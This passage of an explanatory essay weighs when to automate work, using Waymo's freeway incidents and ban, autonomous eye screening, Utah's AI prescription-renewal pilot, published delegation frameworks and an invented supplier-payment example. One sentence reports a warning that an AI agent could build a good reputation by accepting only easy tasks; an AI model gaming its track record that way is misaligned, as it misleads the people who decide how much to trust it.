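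Incidents still occurred on the freeways despite both results. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes those of April and May. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cover those of the autumn.

| 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
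|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six passed closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes |
| May 18 | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars, updated the software and resumed on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Waymo updated the software again on November 6 |
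| November 9 | Three more entered closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways on November 11 |

The day after the last of these incidents, another car tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police hand signals. Only one of the problems had a fix by the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

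A good average can coexist with a ban like this because rare situations hardly affect an average. Suppose roadworks make up 0.1% of all miles:

| | Share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Injury crashes per million miles, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99.9% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Roadworks | 0.1% | 6 | 60 |
| Average | | 3.70 | 0.66 |

In an invented example, the software has 82% fewer crashes overall but is ten times as dangerous in roadworks. Keeping it out of roadworks would affect one mile in 1,000 and prevent 9% of its remaining crashes. Waymo's real record in roadworks could be better or worse. Its published comparison couldn't reveal such a problem, because it excludes freeways and incidents without injuries.

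California couldn't ban the cars only from roadworks, because the cars had failed to recognize roadworks. It had to ban them from freeways, a larger category that included the roadworks and that the cars could reliably identify. Some passengers will now take the same freeways with human drivers, who may be more likely to crash, but Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to show how large the difference in risk is.

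The incidents also came in groups because the cars ran the same software. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, whereas seven human drivers would rarely all steer between the same cones. The people most at risk were construction workers, who had not agreed to take part. Verifiability explains the limit best, because city driving produces enough crashes to measure, while closed lanes are so rare that Waymo twice updated its software and found out on public roads that the update hadn't worked.

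### A diagnosis without a doctor

Colonoscopy software marks possible growths for a doctor to judge, whereas IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, gives a result by itself. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

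The main trial recruited 900 people at ten primary care clinics and had full results for 819. An expert centre read more detailed images and found that 198 of those 819 people had more than mild retinopathy.

| | Software referred | Software cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present (198) | 173 | 25 |
| Disease absent (621) | 65 | 556 |

In the trial, the software found 87% of the cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others. Just over a quarter of its referrals there were false alarms, but in a group where only 10% had the disease, about half would be. Each false alarm sends the patient to an unnecessary appointment with a specialist, who can correct the mistake. A missed case is worse, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, so there is another chance to find it at the next yearly test.

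Software that misses 13% of cases can still find more diabetic eye disease than specialists do, because roughly half of Americans with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination. If 100 patients have the disease and half of them see a specialist who never makes a mistake, the specialist finds 50 cases. Software that tests all 100 during a routine visit finds 87. The software doesn't check for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma, that a specialist might notice, so a patient it clears may still need an eye examination.

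### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription also changes a patient's treatment. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

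The AI in Utah's prescribing pilot can only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for no more than 90 days at a time, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The pilot excludes high-risk drugs. The software checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons the drug might be unsafe, and sends uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

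In the first five months of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals and physicians disputed about 65 of them. Without physician review, the software would have renewed those prescriptions.

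It isn't clear how many of the 65 would have come to harm. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs a blood test first, and the published figures don't show how often doctors disagree with one another. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the software's recommendations without first making their own, so they may have agreed too readily. Utah has begun an independent review.

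Reviewing 250 patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. A doctor with the patient's full record might notice a recent kidney problem that the patient forgets to mention. In May, Utah considered whether to require access to such records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of this access against the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

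Reversibility explains much of where medicine draws the line on automation. Someone gets another chance to correct a mistaken eye screening at the next test, and a mistaken prescription renewal when the prescription runs out. This protection is incomplete, because a drug can cause serious harm well within 90 days. Going without a needed drug can also cause serious harm, which is a reason to speed up renewals for patients who have trouble seeing a doctor.

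### Evidence, custom, liability and labour agreements

One way to tell whether a limit follows from evidence is to ask what result would change it.

| Limit | What it mainly rests on | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on main-line trains | Evidence that people, cars and animals get onto the track | Reliable detection of obstacles, or a closed track |
| Two pilots on an airliner | A lack of proof that one is as safe | The cockpit systems that EASA has listed |
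| No driverless Waymo rides on California's freeways | Repeated entries into closed lanes | Proof that Waymo has corrected the problem |
| Two crew members on a US freight train | Custom, labour politics and limited evidence | No agreed result |
| Physician review of Utah's first 250 patients | Caution and a round number | The results of the review |

When the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person crew rule for most trains in 2016, it acknowledged that it had no reliable statistics showing whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It adopted a rule in 2024. On the New York subway, a union contract settled the matter. An arbitrator ruled in 2005 that the transit agency had broken the contract by running L trains with one crew member instead of two.

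Labour interests affect aviation as well. Pilots' unions welcomed EASA's pause, and AVweb mentions their concern for job security alongside safety. Airlines have an equally obvious interest in paying fewer pilots. We can't tell who is right from either side's interests, but the unions have a stronger case here than in New York because EASA's project examined particular risks and couldn't resolve them.

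Liability can either extend or restrict the use of automation. The company behind IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for the software's results, which made it easier for clinics to use the software without a specialist. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin even though California's order didn't apply there. A company responsible for its whole fleet has good reason to stop every car after a few fail in the same way.

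In medicine, licensing law had reserved prescription renewals for clinicians, whether or not software could do them safely. Utah relaxed the law first and is collecting the safety evidence during a trial of automated renewals. The clinicians in charge of medical licensing there say the scheme blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026).

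EASA asked for evidence of safety before allowing airliners to fly with one pilot. If one airline flight in 5 million ends in a fatal accident and flying with one pilot doubled that rate, 50 million flights would include about 20 fatal accidents instead of 10. A regulator would need about that many flights, more than a year of the world's air traffic, to have a good chance of detecting the change from accidents alone. Utah can learn from its first few hundred automated prescription renewals because a physician still reviews each one before the patient gets the drug.

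## Decision frameworks and a worked example

Most offices have no regulator to tell them which steps to automate, so they need their own procedure for deciding. Researchers have published several, which differ partly because they address different questions.

### Four published procedures

When choosing a level of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too much, and skills. They then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. This order suits a cockpit or a control room, where someone must be ready to take over, but it is less helpful for an invoice program that runs overnight with no operator.

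Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, studied which tasks people want machines to do. They listed 100 tasks, from diagnosing flu to reading a child a bedtime story, and collected 992 usable answers from Americans on a paid survey site. Each person rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust, then chose one of four degrees of automation. The half who imagined doing the task themselves also rated their motivation. The most common choice was for the person to lead and the AI to assist. When they averaged the answers for each task, none of the averages favoured full automation.

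Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. No measure of risk correlated significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Motivation did not correlate significantly across the full set of tasks either, but it seemed to matter for some. For example, people thought a machine could read bedtime stories fairly well and with little danger, but they still wanted to do the reading themselves.

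These survey answers date from before chatbots were widely used, and each task had only about ten responses. People who rated the same task often disagreed. The survey is also a poor guide to safety, because people can trust machines they shouldn't.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, all at Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics of a task in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026): complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resources, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, subjectivity and contextuality (how much sensitive background the work requires). They have in mind a future market in which AI agents hire one another.

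Their most practical rule is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be checked with an available method. For example, "sort out this supplier's account" could become three tasks: list the unpaid invoices, compare each with the delivery record, and add up the balance. A clerk can check each of these in minutes. But splitting may leave a judgement that no check can settle, such as whether to forgive a late delivery. The overall result can also be wrong, even if every piece is correct, because nobody thought to ask for another piece that was needed.

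Tomašev and colleagues use reversibility to decide what happens after an agent fails. The system may give the failed step to another agent if someone can undo it, but must stop or call a person if the step is critical and irreversible. In a long chain of agents, they want points at which an agent either accepts full liability for everything further down the chain or halts and asks the person for new authority. For tasks such as financial transactions, they also propose "safety floors", which are checks that nobody may skip to save time. They report no experiment, and they recommend balancing cost, speed, quality and privacy without saying how much weight each should get.

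*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) provides a lookup table that assigns each task to one of four tiers of AI use. The team rates how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that kind of task before. In Tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. In Tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. In Tier 3, people review only a sample, and in Tier 4 they mainly handle exceptions. If the result is hard to verify or the AI has no record on that kind of task, the task stays in Tier 1. If an error would also be serious, the team may not use AI at all. Every output has a named human owner.

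The table has no row for well-defined, easily checked work on which the AI has only a short record. In Bara's example, a team lets AI help write a script that changes live data, although the only row for a short record rules out AI when errors would be serious. The ratings for seriousness also overlap. A misread invoice could count as a "financial" error, which is serious and limits a task to Tier 2, or as an "internal, correctable" error, which is minor and can allow Tier 4. Bara describes the thresholds as estimates and has not tested the framework in a working team.

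| | Parasuraman and colleagues | Lubars and Tan | Tomašev and colleagues | Bara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Not a main criterion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversibility | Only as part of the risk of a wrong decision | No | Yes | Only in the description of minor errors |
| Insurability | Not a main criterion | No | Mentioned as protection for human users | No |
| Retained understanding | Yes, through loss of skill | Only as interest in learning the task | Yes, by giving people some tasks for practice | Yes, through periods of work without AI |
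| Accountability | Not a main criterion | Yes, as part of risk | Yes | Yes, through a named owner |
| Result | A level for each stage of work | A measure of what people prefer | Design rules for a market of agents | A tier for each task |

Bara does require every delegation to be "reversible", but only in the sense that the team can take the task back from the AI. The requirement doesn't cover undoing what the AI has already done. None of the four treats insurance as a reason to automate more or less.

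### Automation changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation "transforms human practice", so people have to change their skills and routines. They therefore reject the assumption behind deciding step by step, which is that a machine can take over one piece of a job and leave the rest as it was. For the same reason, they reject the lists their title refers to, which compare what "men are better at" with what "machines are better at". The best known, Paul Fitts's list of 1951, credited people with strengths such as improvisation and judgement, and machines with strengths such as speed and repetitive work.

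Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, add that automating one subtask makes the remaining ones depend on each other in new ways. For example, a clerk who types in every invoice might notice when a familiar supplier's letterhead changes, even though nobody has asked her to look for fraud. Software that replaces her may read the invoices more accurately, but the company loses a fraud check that was never on its list of tasks.

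Bradshaw and colleagues also object to placing machines on a single scale of autonomy because they, like Feng and colleagues, distinguish what a machine can do from what people allow it to do. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than they were allowed to, because a large team of engineers directed them closely for fear of an expensive failure. The ten-level scale can describe how much people allow a machine to do, but not whether they are right to allow it.

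A related problem with automating everything possible is that it leaves people with whatever designers found too hard or expensive to automate. Kitchen Soap, a blog for engineers who run websites, quotes the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who would attempt full automation only where designers can anticipate every contingency, and who doubt that such cases exist.

The work left to people after automation can be much harder than their old work was on average. Suppose a clerk used to handle 160 invoices in an eight-hour day, at three minutes each. Software now clears the easy ones and leaves her the disputes, which take 15 minutes each, so she can finish only 32 a day. A manager who judges her by the old number will think she has become slow, or will push her to rush the cases that most need care.

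De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the older approach in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that theories of teamwork between people and machines give broad insight but don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that the 1951 report was less naive than its critics suggest. It warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot could lose their manual skill, and urged caution about assuming that people could take over when a machine broke down. Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

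The critics are right that a list of tasks is not enough, but a company still has to decide whether to automate reading invoices. It can address much of their objection by watching people work before it automates a step, recording what else they do along the way, and assigning those jobs to someone. Afterwards it should measure errors and delays across the whole process as well as in the automated step.

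### Three ways to combine the criteria

An organization that has assessed a step on several criteria could combine the results into a weighted score. Suppose a hospital rates an automatic drug pump from 0 to 10 on the four criteria and on accountability, gives them equal weight, and automates anything that averages at least 7. The pump's log shows within a second whether a dose was right, so the pump gets 10 for verifiability. It gets 9 each for insurance, the nurses' knowledge and accountability. The drug has no antidote, so the pump gets 0 for reversibility. The average is 7.4, so the pump passes, although the log shows an overdose only after the patient has received it.

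A veto rule, which leaves any step that fails a criterion to people, would rule out the pump. It would also rule out car airbags. Nobody can review the decision to inflate an airbag beforehand or undo it afterwards, and no driver could react quickly enough to inflate one by hand. The rule goes wrong because it doesn't compare the machine with the alternative. If a clerk's payment to a fraudster is as hard to recover as a program's, that difficulty is no reason to prefer the clerk.

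The remaining approach is substitution, in which strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this can fail. The department could cancel any wrong debt, so in theory reversibility made up for the lack of checking. But recipients had to find and prove the errors, and a later refund could not undo the distress.

Substitution works better when both safeguards reduce the same harm. If a check catches a share *c* of errors, and people notice and fully reverse a share *r* of the rest, the share that causes lasting harm is

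(1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

A weak check that catches 15% of errors, followed by an undo that works on 95% of the rest, leaves about 4% of errors uncorrected. A strong check that catches 70%, with no undo, leaves 30%. This assumes the undo works as well on the errors the check missed as on any others. The formula omits insurance because insurance changes who pays for the harm, not how much harm there is.

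These cases suggest a mixed rule. The organization first sets limits that must hold whatever the step's other strengths. For example, a named person must answer for the step, and no single failure may bankrupt the company. Safety floors of the kind Tomašev and colleagues propose would also be among these limits. Within them, better checking can make up for a weaker ability to undo mistakes, and vice versa, and the organization compares the total cost of automating the step with that of having a person do it. Someone has to choose and defend the limits, because the cost comparison can't determine them.

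### Paying suppliers

This example uses an imaginary company that pays 50,000 invoices a year, averaging $2,000 each, or $100 million in all. The table shows what would happen if software did each of five steps with the company's current checks. All the company's figures are invented.

| Step | Cases a year | Software errors a year | Left after the check | Left after any undo | Loss per remaining error | Loss a year |
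|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Matching them to orders | 40,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Approving those under $5,000 | 36,000 | 360 | 306 | 15 | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 600 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.54 | $150,000 | $81,000 |
| Sending the money | 50,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | $2,000 | $200 |

Reading invoices is the easiest step to decide on. Software reads an invoice for 10 cents and a clerk for $3, so using software saves the company $145,000 a year. The clerk would make half as many mistakes, but that would reduce losses by only $2,000. Adding up the lines and comparing the result with the printed total finds most misread figures. The company should also replace the clerk's unofficial fraud check, for instance by having the software flag any invoice whose bank details differ from those on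 file.

For matching, the software compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record. It clears the 40,000 that agree exactly and sends the other 10,000 to clerks. The main danger is a bad delivery record. If warehouse staff mark boxes as received without opening them, the company can pay for goods it never got even though the invoice matches. More accurate software wouldn't help, so the company would do better to open a random sample of boxes.

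### Where a fast undo makes up for a weak check

The check at the approval step is poor. A finance manager clicks through 144 small invoices a day, and in a test with planted errors she caught 15% of them. If payments could not be reversed, the 306 errors she misses each year would cost $306,000.

But the company waits three days after approving an invoice before it sends the money, and in the meantime it e-mails the employee who ordered the goods. She knows whether they arrived and can cancel the approval with one click. If errors take a day on average to come to light, the earlier formula for the undo window gives e^(−3), so about 5% of them remain undetected when the money is sent. That is 15 errors, costing $15,000.

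Employees spend ten seconds reading each e-mail, or 100 hours a year, which costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. The manager's clicks take just as long but prevent fewer than three lasting errors a year once the e-mails are in place, saving about $2,700. The company can therefore drop the clicks and let the software approve small invoices unless someone objects within three days, although lasting errors rise from 15 to 18 a year.

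The result is weaker if some errors are never found. Suppose employees overlook a fifth of them however long the company waits. About 86 errors then remain, costing $86,000. A careful review that caught 70% of errors would save about $60,000 of this, but at $5 an invoice it would cost $180,000. The undo is still the better choice for small invoices. But an employee who is cheating the company won't object to her own fraudulent invoice, so a manager who didn't place the order should approve each larger payment.

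### Where insurance does not

The software's errors in changing bank details are frauds, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks the company to send future payments to a new account. The software is wrong about only 0.2% of requests, a tenth of its error rate for reading invoices. Judged by error rate alone, changing bank details looks like the second-safest decision to automate, after sending the money. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2025) surveyed organizations about payment fraud in 2024, and 60% of respondents cited this kind of impersonation. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted $3 billion in reported losses in 2025 from business e-mail compromise, the wider category that includes it.

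In the example, six of the 600 requests a year are fraudulent, and the software accepts 1.2 of them on average. A clerk who rereads the same e-mail catches a tenth of those, because an e-mail that fooled the software usually looks convincing to her too. Phoning the supplier on the number already on file gives her information that the criminal probably doesn't control. If the calls catch 95% of the frauds the software missed, one fraud succeeds about every 17 years, and the expected loss falls from $81,000 a year with rereading to $4,500. At $20 each, the calls cost $12,000 a year.

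Anyone in the office can restore the old account number in seconds, but that doesn't bring back money already sent. The example assumes that the company recovers half of it. According to the news site Security Point Break (2026), an FBI team handled 3,900 such cases in 2025 and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. Those figures cover only cases that reached the team, and frozen money may not be returned. AFP found that 22% of organizations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before. A three-day wait, which works well for approvals, would help little here because the real supplier notices nothing until a payment fails to arrive.

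Suppose an insurer offers to cover payment fraud for $10,000 a year, with a $25,000 deductible and a limit of $1 million per event. If the company bought this policy instead of making the calls, it would expect to pay $37,000 a year in premiums and deductibles, compared with $16,500 for the calls and the remaining losses. Without a deductible, the policy would cost $10,000 and the company would save money by dropping the calls. But about one fraud a year would still succeed, and an unpaid supplier might be unable to pay its own staff while the parties argued over who should bear the loss.

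The insurance policy also would not cover the worst-case loss. A criminal who found a forged letter that the software accepted could use it to impersonate 40 suppliers in one week. At $150,000 each, the company could lose $6 million before recovering anything, six times the policy limit. With the calls, about two of the 40 requests would get through, and the number of calls about false requests would probably alert someone sooner. The software can therefore refuse or delay a request, but only a person who has made the call should accept one.

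### Sending the money, and the choice for each step

Sending the money has the smallest expected loss, but that average doesn't show how bad a single day could be. The company normally pays out $400,000 a day. If a fault made the program send the same day's payments 20 times, the company would pay out $8 million. Most suppliers would return the extra money, but the company might not have enough cash for wages until they did.

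Asking a person to approve every payment again would add little, since she would be comparing two lists, which a program does better. A daily cap is more useful. If the program can't send more than $600,000 a day, a fault can cause at most $200,000 in overpayments before the program stops. The treasurer can raise the cap on busy days. Giving each payment a unique key would also prevent most duplicates.

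With these changes, the company can assess the other criteria and choose a level for each step from the ten-level scale. The insurance column assumes a policy that covers mistakes as well as fraud.

| Step | Worst event | Insurer would pay | Staff who can do it unaided | Who answers for it | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | $40,000 | $15,000 | 8 | Accounts manager | 9: acts, and reports only doubtful invoices |
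| Matching | $200,000 | $175,000 | 6 | Accounts manager | 9 for exact matches, 4 for the rest |
| Approving | $400,000 | $375,000 | 12 | Head of the department that ordered | 6 under $5,000, 5 for larger invoices |
| Changing bank details | $300,000 | $275,000 | 4 | Finance director | 4: recommends, and a person decides after a call |
| Sending | $200,000 | $175,000 | 2 | Treasurer | 7 within the cap, 5 above it |

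The loss from each worst-case event is now within the policy's limit, so insurance can cover losses the other safeguards don't prevent. The weakest entry is manual payment, which only two people can do. If one is on holiday when the other falls ill, a software failure would stop all payments, so the company should train a third. Staff could also process one day's invoices by hand each quarter, which is 200 of 12,500, or 1.6%.

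### Raising and lowering the level on evidence

These levels should change as the company learns more. Bara requires a task to spend at least three work cycles in Tier 1, five in Tier 2 and eight in Tier 3 before moving up from each, which takes at least 32 weeks in total with two-week cycles. After a critical error, the task moves down at once, and any team member can order this without approval. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that agents with little track record face spending caps and compulsory oversight, and that the system automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops.

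Counting cycles measures time, but a company also needs to know how many cases its software has handled, because the same five cycles could include 30 cases or 3,000. If the software handles *n* independent cases without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. The rate could still be about 10% after 30 clean cases, but it is probably below 0.1% after 3,000.

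The cases also have to resemble the new work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. If the company wants to raise its limit for automatic approval from $5,000 to $10,000, it can learn little from thousands of $50 invoices. It could instead have the software judge 300 invoices between $5,000 and $10,000 while managers decide on them without seeing its answers. If careful checks find no mistakes by the software, its error rate in that range is probably below 1%.

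Other evidence would lower the level of automation. Automatic approval depends on finding errors within about a day. If new tests show that finding them now takes two days, 22% will remain undetected after the three-day wait instead of 5%, and lasting errors will rise from 18 a year to about 80. The company could wait six days, which would bring lasting errors back to 18 a year but delay payments to suppliers, or go back to having people approve the invoices.

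Bank details will probably stay at a low level of automation for years. Before dropping the phone calls, the company would want to know that the software misses no more than 5% of frauds. To show this with 95% confidence, the software would have to catch 59 frauds in a row, which would take almost ten years at six frauds a year. Planted forgeries would provide evidence sooner, but only about tricks that the testers already know.

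Reducing automation too quickly can also cause trouble. Software that approves 36,000 invoices a year will make some costly mistakes by chance, and a company that returned the whole step to people after each one would keep switching back and forth. It could reserve that response for errors that show a new weakness, or for an error rate above a limit set in advance. At three minutes each, 144 approvals a day take more than seven hours, so the company has to keep trained staff equivalent to about one full-time person available to take the work back at short notice.
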